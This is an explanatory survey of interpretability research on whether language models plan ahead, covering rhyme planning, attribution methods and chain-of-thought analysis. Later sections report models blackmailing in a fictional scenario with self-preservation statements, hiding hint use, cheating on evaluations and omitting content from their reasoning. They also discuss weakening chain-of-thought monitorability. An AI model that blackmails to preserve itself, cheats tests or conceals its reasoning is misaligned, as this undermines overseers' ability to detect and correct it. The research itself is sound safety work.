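A = aₛ × w

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w is the total weight of the paths between them. The effects that reach a target add up to its input, and the target becomes active if this input exceeds a threshold.

The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has activation 3 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 2 and 1.2, for a total input of 3.2. If the threshold is 3, "say Austin" needs both contributions, and if it is 1, either is enough. The graph has the same two arrows in both cases, so the arrows don't show whether both contributions are needed. An attribution graph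 includes intermediate steps that a heatmap lacks, but each arrow is still an attribution and has the same weakness.

A complete graph can have millions of arrows, so a pruning algorithm keeps only the features and arrows that most influence the output. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. Researchers then group the remaining features by hand and label each group.

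The graph describes the substitute model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. Researchers test it by changing features in the original model. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

### The rabbit and the habit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They used a transcoder with 30 million features. In one prompt, they asked the model for a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

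When the researchers traced the graph back from "rabbit", they found that an important part of it lay at the line break, before the model had written any of the line. Features at "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "it". These activated features for two candidates, "rabbit" and "habit", at the line break, and the "rabbit" features then contributed to the last word of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, combining features for sound and meaning only when it reached the last word.

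Another graph, for the word "like", showed that the plan also affected the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which made "like" more probable. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they suppressed both the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green". They tried this last change at each position in turn, and it affected the final word only when they made it at the line break.

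The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", the model originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with the "green" feature added it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is strong evidence that the model has a plan representation and uses it for look-ahead. The 70% measures how often the model ends the line with an artificially planned word, even one that doesn't rhyme, not how often it plans on its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may have no features for some of the words. The experiments also don't show how the model chooses between "rabbit" and "habit", so they are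 weaker evidence that it evaluates its options than that it plans.

### What the graph leaves out

Each graph covers one prompt. The carrot couplet shows that the mechanism exists, but analyzing a second couplet requires a new graph, with its own error nodes and attention weights. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

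The method has two built-in gaps. Its error nodes stand for computation that the features do not capture, and nobody can interpret them. It also holds the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one position to another but not why. For a couplet, the graph cannot explain how the model comes to attend to the line break when it uses the planned word.

The substitute might also reach the same answer through different steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, demonstrates this in a toy network of logical operations whose workings are known. The transcoder rewrote a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and the usual penalty for having many active features encouraged it to do so. This matters for planning because the order of the intermediate steps is part of what researchers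 want to explain. Interventions on the original model's output are a good safeguard, but they test only the steps that researchers think to change.

### Planning for an accountant

Haiku's parameters are not public, so other researchers turned to open models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning inside a model's activations. A representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word at some point after the next token (forward planning), and must also cause it to write earlier words that lead up to that word (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", activations at "Texas" might already encode "Austin" and cause the model to write it. That would be forward planning only, because "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

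The simplest tasks require planning one word beyond the next. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", so the model has to identify the profession before it can choose between "a" and "an". In a second task, the model has to choose "is" or "are" according to how many dogs are left after a subtraction. In a third, it has to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la".

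In tests of the Qwen-3 family, the smallest models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always chose "a" over "an". Performance improved with size, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. On the subtraction task, some smaller models calculated correctly but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog", so an inability to work out the answer does not fully explain their failures.

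In attribution graphs, features for "accountant" activated "say an" features before the model had written either word. Hanna and Ameisen then set such features to zero in cases that a model got right, and multiplied them by five in cases it got wrong. Zeroing them made "an" less likely and amplifying them made it much more likely, including in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and needs no planning.

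The "accountant" feature raises the score of "an" largely through intermediate features such as "say an", rather than directly. When Hanna and Ameisen repeated the experiment with all other features held fixed, the effect became much weaker. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word, which would require no planning, but they argue that this is much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where they found similar features. Results were weaker on the Spanish task, where the planning features responded to the word's English translation, which has no grammatical gender.

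Couplets were harder for the same models. The largest produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time, but its graphs differed from Haiku's and showed little planning at the start of the second line. Near the end of that line, "near end of line" features became active and caused the attention heads to attend to the end of the first line. The heads retrieved features for the sound of that ending, which raised the scores of rhyming words.

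Hanna and Ameisen suppressed these sound features at the end of the first line and added those of another rhyme. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, so there was forward planning. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without this change, then had the model fill it in with the change applied. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both sets of lines, so the lines written with the change did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones.

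A few graphs did contain plans for short phrases. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". When the researchers added such features to the opening of a children's story, the larger models more often wrote a fitting phrase containing the word.

### A handover at the line break

Claude Haiku represented its planned rhyme at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested whether open models do the same by comparing probes with activation patching in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion parameters.

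The probes were trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the final rhyme word. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did clearly better than one at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, this advantage rose from 11 percentage points at one billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. On general text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. The line break thus seems to contain unusually detailed information about the coming rhyme.

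Patching showed that most of the models don't use this information. Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched between the two runs and counted how often the second line switched to the other rhyme. These are the results when they replaced the activations in all layers at one position:

| Model | Last word of first line | Line break |
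|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time showed how Gemma-3-27B differs. In its early layers, changing the last word had a strong effect, but changing the line break had none. Around layer 30 of 62, the effect shifted from the last word to the line break, where it peaked at 63% in layer 33. The model apparently copies the rhyme to the line break at this depth and reads it from there while writing the line.

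Attention heads copy the rhyme information from the last word. Patching any single head had no measurable effect, and patching the three that attended most strongly to the last word had almost none. Patching the top five heads together, all in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 46% of cases. A stricter test, which isolated the path from the last word through these heads, switched it in 57% of cases, or 90% of the peak effect. Patching heads only one at a time would have missed the mechanism, presumably because the unpatched heads still supplied the original rhyme.

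These percentages come from only five pairs of prompts, with 20 generated lines for each, so the true value at the 63% peak could plausibly be from 48% to 78%. A separate steering experiment produced the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

### Steering 23 models

The steering method came from Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, who tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten groups of rhymes and averaged a model's activations over each group. The steering vector from one rhyme to another is

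s = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the old rhyme)

They added it at only one position, either the last word of the first line or the line break. For instance, one model followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead.

Steering at the last word worked in every model, though less well in the few that rhymed poorly without steering. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This result agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test the Gemma 2 family.

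Maar and colleagues also tested for backward planning. They removed the last word of the second line and had the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. If the line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model's word should often belong to the right rhyme group. It did more often than chance in all the models, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to the original one.

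In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the first line into the second. In one couplet, the model had written "And stood for years, enduring" and could continue with "every trick" or, under steering, "sun and rain". The score of "sun and rain" minus that of "every trick" was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it. Changing only the two heads raised the difference to 4.61, producing 89% of the full steering effect. In three other couplets, the heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect. They attended to the first line throughout the second, but made a significant difference only at certain words, usually near the end.

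The same heads contributed little when the models answered questions. In that task, steering any of the 23 models towards a different answer also changed its choice between "a" and "an" before the answer.

### Improvised verse and planned code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* applied the test of planning from the first section to the carrot couplet. The test requires features for a specific future token to influence the words before it. An instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit," but no group of features passed the test. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, where features for the word's sound combined with features for compulsion, which responded to phrases like "had to grab". Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Haiku.

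The same model sometimes planned when it wrote short Python programs. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. The correct code contains "x[1]", because Python counts from zero, and features for "1" were active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this part. Suppressing them made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. In another task, suppressing features for a "2" that appears later in a formula made the model switch to a different, incorrect method. However, a feature for "1" might partly encode the first task's instruction to use the second element, so suppressing it could remove information about the task as well as the plan.

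The model improvised on other programs, and even on neighbouring tokens of the same program. The version without instruction training also solved the improvised cases consistently, but did worse on the ones that involved planning. The paper concludes that instruction training refines planning that already exists in the model.

### Why the answers differ

The studies of couplets changed different things at different positions, and only some of them checked the middle of the line.

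| Study | Models | What the researchers changed | Did the final word change? | Did the line prepare for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Features for planned words, at the line break | In 70% of cases | Yes, in the examples |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, up to 14B | Features for sounds, end of first line | In about 40%, for larger models | No clear sign |
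| Maar and colleagues | 23 open models, up to 32B | Average activations for a rhyme, last word or line break | Yes, mostly at the last word | Yes, more than chance |
| Ma and Rui | Three open families, up to 70B | All activations, last word or line break | At the last word in most; at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma 2 2B | Features for "habit" | Only just before the word | No |

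The strength of the evidence for planning depends most on where the activations are changed. Changing them at the last word of the first line is much like changing the word itself, so even a model that improvised, and attended to that word only when it needed a rhyme, would switch rhymes. The result in the last-word column is therefore weak evidence of planning. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, since the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before starting the second line. But a model without such an effect might still plan by attending to the last word of the first line while it writes the second.

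The studies also use different definitions of a plan. Haiku had features for the words "rabbit" and "habit", whereas the steering vectors and the Qwen-3 features encode only a sound. A model that chooses a sound early and the word late would pass the test of Maar and colleagues if the sound influenced the line, but it would fail a test that requires a specific future word.

Maar and colleagues reached a different conclusion about backward planning from Hanna and Ameisen, though both groups tested Qwen-3 models. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so the model could infer the missing word only from the second. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled the gap, so it had the new rhyme whichever line it was given, and a small contribution from the line would have been hard to detect. A model could also pass Maar and colleagues' test using only a short phrase, since "bathed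 in a golden" is almost enough to predict "light". Most of the evidence from open models fits planning over the last few words of a line, with little sign of a plan for the whole line.

The results for "a" and "an" are easier to reconcile. Maar and colleagues measured whether steering shifted the model's choice, while Hanna and Ameisen measured whether the model chose correctly. A model can have a weak planning mechanism that makes "an" more likely but seldom overcomes the model's preference for "a", as in the Qwen-3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

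Size helps, but it doesn't determine where a model stores a rhyme. Gemma2 9B uses the line break to store it and the larger Llama-3.1-70B does not, and nobody has identified what difference in design or training causes this. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn separate planning mechanisms for common and useful cases instead of one general planner. Maar and colleagues' finding that models use different attention heads for rhymes and for questions supports this.

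Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training puts little pressure on models to plan more than they do. Backward planning is hard to learn because each task needs its own way of working back from the goal. And as in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, a mistake during training doesn't make the next prediction harder. If a model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text still supplies "an". In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own output, including its mistakes, so Hanna and Ameisen expect this kind of training to put more pressure on models to plan.

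## Reasoning models that write out long chains of thought

Reasoning models are language models that write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Haiku had to keep its planned rhyme in its activations until the end of the line, but a reasoning model can also write its plan in its chain of thought.

Each token in the chain is an output when the model writes it and an input from then on. A fact in the prompt can therefore affect the answer in two ways. Attention heads can retrieve activations directly from the fact's position, or the fact can influence a written step that the model uses later. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract* that this makes it unclear what an attribution method should count as a feature.

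Writing out the reasoning matters most for long problems. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can compute before each token, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' tree-climbing network. If the model writes down an intermediate result, its next pass through the layers can start from that result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long serial reasoning in a transformer therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as working memory.

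*Counting on Thinking* (2026) describes models that reasoned in writing about a sequence of letters. After they went back over the letters and wrote down counts, their answers reflected all the letters almost equally. But as they wrote the answer, their attention to the letters themselves was still concentrated on the two ends of the sequence. The paper infers that the answer depends on this written summary and suggests interventions that could test this.

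### Scores that stop at the written steps

Most attribution methods for language models explain one token at a time. To explain M tokens in a context of N tokens, they score up to N tokens for each of the M, so the computation grows with M × N. A chain of 5,000 tokens after a prompt of 1,000 requires up to 30 million scores. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, report that integrated gradients can take over ten hours to explain one 5,000-token text.

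They also found that the written reasoning receives scores that should go to the prompt. In a pilot test, Qwen-3 8B had to combine facts scattered through a long text. The reasoning received about 80% of the total score, and over 90% as it grew longer. The top tenth of prompt tokens by score included 26% of the relevant ones when the model answered directly, but fewer than 10% when it reasoned first. The pilot used only one example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

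The absorbed scores are not exactly wrong, since an answer may well depend most directly on the last written step. But they don't show which facts in the prompt led to that step.

### Tracing scores back through the chain

Pan and colleagues' remedy, called FlashTrace, scores a whole span of text at once. In an attention head, source token j contributes αᵢⱼvⱼ to target token i, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and vⱼ is a vector that depends only on the source. The total contribution to a span is therefore

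Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢⱼ vⱼ = vⱼ × Σᵢ wᵢ αᵢⱼ

where wᵢ is the weight of each target token. The method still adds up an attention weight for every pair of tokens, but these are single numbers. It computes the vectors, which have thousands of entries, only once per source.

If Y is the sum of the span's activations and Z is the part that came from one source, the source's score is

max(0, ‖Y‖₁ − ‖Y − Z‖₁)

The score is how much Y would shrink without Z. If Y is (3, 1) and Z is (2, 0), the score is 4 − 2 = 2. If Z is (0, −1), removing it would make Y larger, so the score is 0.

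To get past the written reasoning, FlashTrace repeats the scoring:

1. It scores all earlier tokens for their contribution to the answer and scales the scores to add up to 1.
2. It uses the scores of the reasoning tokens as weights and makes the weighted reasoning the new target.
3. It scores the earlier tokens again for this target. Each repetition is called a hop.
4. It adds up the prompt's scores from all passes, using the formula

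A = A⁽⁰⁾ + ρ₀A⁽¹⁾ + ρ₀ρ₁A⁽²⁾ + …

where A⁽ᵏ⁾ contains the prompt's scores in pass k, and ρₖ is the share of that pass's score that went to the reasoning.

Suppose a model solves the corridor puzzle from the first section and writes three steps before it answers "right":

1. The key is two steps away.
2. From there the exit is five steps away, so the route takes seven.
3. The battery lasts for eight, so the route works.

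Suppose also that the answer gets 90% of its score from step 3 and 10% directly from the key's position in the prompt. Step 3 gets 60% from step 2 and 40% from the battery limit. Step 2 gets 50% from step 1 and 50% from the exit's position, and step 1 gets 100% from the key's position.

| Scores after | Key | Exit | Battery | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
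| One hop | 0.10 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Two hops | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| Three hops | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0 |

The exit's final score, for instance, is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.27. If a researcher stopped after the first pass and ignored the written steps, the key would get all the credit. The example simplifies the method, which scores activations for the whole span together rather than sentence by sentence.

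### Speed and faithfulness

With a 100-token prompt, FlashTrace took under 20 seconds to explain a text of 5,000 tokens, while information flow routes (IFR), an older method it builds on, took more than 38 minutes. This advantage depends on the length of the text being explained. On questions with 4,096 tokens of context, FlashTrace took 9.1 seconds, IFR took 12.7, and AttnLRP, another older method, took 2.6.

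FlashTrace improved most over older methods on a task where the model follows a chain of variable assignments through distracting text. It ranked between 51% and 76% of the relevant tokens in the top tenth of prompt tokens, compared with at most 25% for any older method. On the hardest retrieval task, which required retrieving eight separate items, FlashTrace found only 7.5% of them, about the same as AttnLRP.

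Pan and colleagues also used a deletion test called RISE. It masks the highest-scoring prompt tokens in stages and averages the probability that the model still gives to its original text, so a lower score is better. FlashTrace scored 0.348 on competition mathematics, against 0.354 for IFR. On MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions, FlashTrace scored 0.128 and IFR scored 0.146.

Hops contributed little to these results. On MoreHopQA, the RISE score was 0.127 with no hops, 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three. A second measure improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one hop. On this task, most of the advantage over IFR probably comes from scoring the whole span together, although Pan and colleagues conclude that hops significantly improve faithfulness. Their main experiments used one hop, which would leave the exit in the corridor example with a score of zero. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026)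 has a similar aim for models that reason about images as well as text. It accounts for both the input's direct contributions and those that pass through reasoning tokens.

*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks all the prompt tokens under study at once, measures how much less probable the model's full response becomes, and divides the difference among the tokens. A token can get a negative score if it made the response less probable. On the same examples and model, DeltaTrace had better RISE scores than FlashTrace on 10 of 13 tasks, including 0.070 on MoreHopQA. It did worse on the three retrieval tasks with several queries.

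When two changing quantities are multiplied together, DeltaTrace splits their joint effect equally between them, as Shapley values do. Its scores therefore still can't show whether the answer needed two facts together or whether either one alone was enough.

### Resampling a chain from one sentence

These methods explain text that the model has already written but do not show what it would have written otherwise. This is a serious gap for studying planning, because a different early decision can change everything that follows.

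To fill it, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model continue differently. They cut a chain of thought just before a sentence S and let the model continue 100 times, each time with a new sentence T in place of S. They also collect 100 continuations that keep S. They then drop the cases where T means much the same as S and compare the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer with T) ‖ p(answer with S) ]

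where D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions are the same. Suppose that 80% of the continuations with S end in the answer 19 and 20% in the answer 20, while with T the shares are 30% and 70%. The importance of S is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

Bogdan and colleagues applied this to a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect chain for each. The chains averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those where the model backtracked, were more important than sentences that recalled facts or calculated, even though calculation was the most common type.

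An older test interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. In this test, calculations have the largest effect instead. The rankings differ because a calculation changes the answer the model would give at that point, but once the model has committed to a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, and its expected accuracy fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it proposed converting the number to decimal, and expected accuracy rose sharply. It got 419,430, calculated that this takes 19 bits, flagged the conflict with 20, and checked its arithmetic. It then found its mistake: the leading 6 needs only three bits. Forcing the model to answer immediately after sentence 13 did not reveal that sentence's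 importance, because the model had not yet done the conversion.

In this chain the model produced a candidate answer, tested it against another and dropped it, which is a kind of search in text. Resampling shows that the decision in sentence 13 mattered, but explaining why the model made it would require examining the activations before that sentence.

Bogdan and colleagues also tested two measures based on attention. Some attention heads focus on a few earlier sentences, which again mostly involve planning, uncertainty or checking. But the attention a sentence received correlated only weakly (0.22) with its effect on later sentences in the resampling test. The second measure, which blocks attention to a sentence and records the effect on later ones, had a similar correlation with the resampling results (0.20). Attention is therefore at best a rough guide to a sentence's influence. *Hiding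 in Plain Sight* (2026) used the attention measure on a smaller DeepSeek model and also found that many influential sentences concern planning or self-reflection, but this does not replicate the resampling result.

The choice of problems also limits the finding. If a model always solves a problem, the answers are the same with or without any given sentence, so every sentence has an importance of zero.

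### Ideas that come back

A sentence can also look unimportant because the model would soon write the same idea again if the sentence were removed, much as backup heads can hide the importance of the main ones. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by resampling until the idea no longer reappears anywhere in the chain, then measuring its importance using only those chains.

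They tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the models sometimes resort to blackmail. All types of sentence seemed about equally important under the original measure, but planning sentences stood out as more important under the new one. Statements of self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually disappeared after one to four interventions and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. The models' stated motive apparently had little effect on their decision.

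Macar and colleagues also found that inserting handwritten sentences into a chain had little effect on the model's decision. Sentences with the intended meaning had much larger effects when the model generated them itself at that point, sometimes eliminating blackmail. Experiments that edit a chain by hand may therefore underestimate how much its content matters.

Resampling takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 144 sentences needs more than 14,000 continuations. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) instead masks parts of the chain and fits a causal model to the effects. The method can mask several parts at once, which could in principle reveal sentences that can substitute for one another.

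*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) reports that early, isolated corrections are often compatible with a correct answer, while clusters of backtracking late in a chain tend to accompany wrong ones. This is a correlation, and the clusters may occur because the model can't solve the problem.

### When the text reflects the computation

A written step can affect the answer even if the text omits the reason for that step. Macar and colleagues gave a DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion. They picked 40 chains of thought in which the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

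The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually with the length of the copied text. The hint had therefore influenced many small choices, such as which fact to recall. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint. Resampling can show that these written steps affected the answer, but someone reading only the chain would not learn about the hint.

A chain of thought is most informative when the model cannot solve the problem without writing it. If the model can, the text may omit important parts of the reasoning. For example, in path-finding tests by Xu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 planned seven steps ahead without writing anything. The UK AI Security Institute found that every model it tested for cheating on evaluations attempted to cheat, often with no reasoning about cheating in the chain of thought.

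*Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, found that reading a model's chain of thought reveals more misbehaviour than looking at its actions alone, and that longer chains usually reveal more. In March 2026, OpenAI also reported that models were bad at controlling what their reasoning text contained, which made deliberate concealment less likely.

More recent evidence is less reassuring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to oversee models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected.

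*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of these results from 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out its working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The tests did not measure how often models do this without instructions.

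If long serial reasoning depends on the written text, models will still need to write out steps for sufficiently long problems. But they can now solve a wider range of shorter problems without written steps, and researchers need tools that read the activations to study how they solve these.

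## Reading reasoning that a language model does not write down

The Jacobian lens converts a language model's activations into a ranked list of words, some of which appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed it at Anthropic and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They compare the listed words to the contents of a "global workspace", which in one theory of the brain is a small store of information that many separate processes can access. They take no position on whether models have subjective experience.

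### An average over many prompts

The simpler logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues adapted for chess, applies a model's output layer directly to activations from an earlier layer. It works poorly in the early layers because they encode information differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens translates the activations before applying the output layer.

A Jacobian is a table of gradients, in which each entry is the rate at which one output number changes with one input number. Here the inputs are the activations h at layer ℓ and position t, and the outputs are the final layer's activations at position t′. The lens uses

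Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

where the average covers 1,000 prompts, all positions t in them, and all positions t′ from t onwards. Including later positions matters for planning, since the model may not write a planned word until many tokens later. The reading for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jₗ h))

where norm rescales the result, W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 1.

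Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effect in one particular prompt. Suppose a direction in the activations encodes "spider". In a prompt that asks how many legs the animal has, strengthening this direction raises the score of "8" by 3, and a gradient from that prompt alone would rank "8" first. In other prompts, strengthening it has no effect on "8" but usually raises the score of "spider" by about 1, because the word may come up later. If one prompt in 1,000 asks about legs, the average effect is 0.003 on "8" and about 1 on "spider".

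Another older method, the tuned lens, also learns a translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to show the answer early and miss the steps that lead to it.

### Swapping a step that the model never writes

Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". It never writes "spider", but the lens ranks that word highly in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses it, the researchers swapped "spider" with "ant". Every token has a lens vector, the direction that raises its score in the lens. With the two lens vectors as the columns of V, and c for the amounts of each in the activations, the edit is

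h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two amounts. If the activations contain 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they contain 0.5 and 3 afterwards, and nothing else changes. The model then answered "6".

On 50 such questions, each with one unwritten step, the swap made the matching answer the model's top prediction in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer did, so the model seems to use the concept before it has the answer. This makes it less likely that the "spider" vector worked only because it already contained some of the answer "8".

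Another experiment compared the part of a concept that the lens can read with the part it cannot. The researchers averaged the activations from differently worded prompts that all implied the same concept, such as China, and subtracted the average for all concepts. They approximated the result with 25 lens vectors, which captured only about 10% to 15% of its variation. They then swapped this part and the remainder separately on 90 questions.

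| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens vectors of the two concepts | 60% |
| The readable part of the averaged activations | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the readable part held at its original values | 6% |

The readable part is small but produces most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the readable part.

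The lens can also show several steps in order. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49 in a single pass. The intermediate result 21 reached the top of the list about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at these depths. The model reasons serially here without writing down the steps, but it isn't planning, because the formula fixes what to calculate next.

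### A planned rhyme and a change of strategy

One example does concern planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the lens already ranked "fight" highly at the start of this second line. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "fight" with "light", the line ended in "morning light". The planned rhyme had therefore also affected the word before it. Hanna and Ameisen looked for this kind of backward planning in smaller models.

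But "morning" comes right before "light", so the result also fits a plan for a two-word phrase, as does most of the evidence from open models. The researchers made the swap at every position, so unlike the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, this one doesn't locate the plan at the line break. One couplet also can't show how often the model plans this way.

In a second example, the prompt contained a series of choices between A and B, ending in A. It also included a statement that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad, and an instruction to consider repeating or switching its choice. Both strategies appeared in the prompt, but the lens ranked only the appropriate one highly, "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging the model's internal representations of the two strategies reversed its choice in both versions, so the model acts on the decision that the lens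 detected. The model could have made that decision with a simple rule, "repeat if happy, otherwise switch", so the experiment doesn't show that it compared the consequences of A and B.

### What still works without the readable part

To find out what else depends on these words, the researchers removed the ten strongest lens vectors at each position, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect its reasoning more than its ability to name an answer.

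With the widest band, accuracy on the questions with an unwritten step fell almost to zero. Performance on translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets dropped well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical, find an answer in a passage and do multiple-choice tests about as well as before. Its performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly, apparently because the written steps replaced some of what it would otherwise have had to hold in its activations.

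The lens can miss information that the model uses. The researchers gave the model passages with lines of a fixed width, and it continued them with line breaks in roughly the right places, which requires keeping track of how much room is left on the line. But no numbers appeared in the lens, and swapping the vectors for the forties with those for the sixties did not move the breaks. When the researchers asked the model for the width of a line, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Gurnee and colleagues call the processing behind the line breaks "automatic" and suggest that well-practised misbehaviour might also escape the lens.

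### The limits of a list of words

Each lens vector stands for a single token, so a concept that takes several tokens to name may not show up, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. In the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise. In later layers, about 25 lens vectors are active at a time, and they account for at most 10% of the variation in the activations.

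The capacity for unrelated content seems even smaller. As the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the words read so far at any comma, and only one or two at any single layer. This could limit how many separate plan steps the model can hold in readable form, although a long plan might also occupy activity that the lens doesn't cover.

Like attribution scores, a list of words doesn't show how its items combine. It also doesn't show the order of the steps in a plan. The swaps provide evidence about these relations, but only the ones researchers think to test.

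In a short note in *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients, which distort the average. Their "J++ lens" groups similar activations, computes a separate Jacobian for each group, and learns how much weight to give each group, mostly by discarding the bad ones. It computes the Jacobians with layer-wise relevance propagation, an improvement taken from another variant, the R-lens. In their tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens. The original lens may therefore miss concepts that are present in the activations.

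### Descriptions in full sentences

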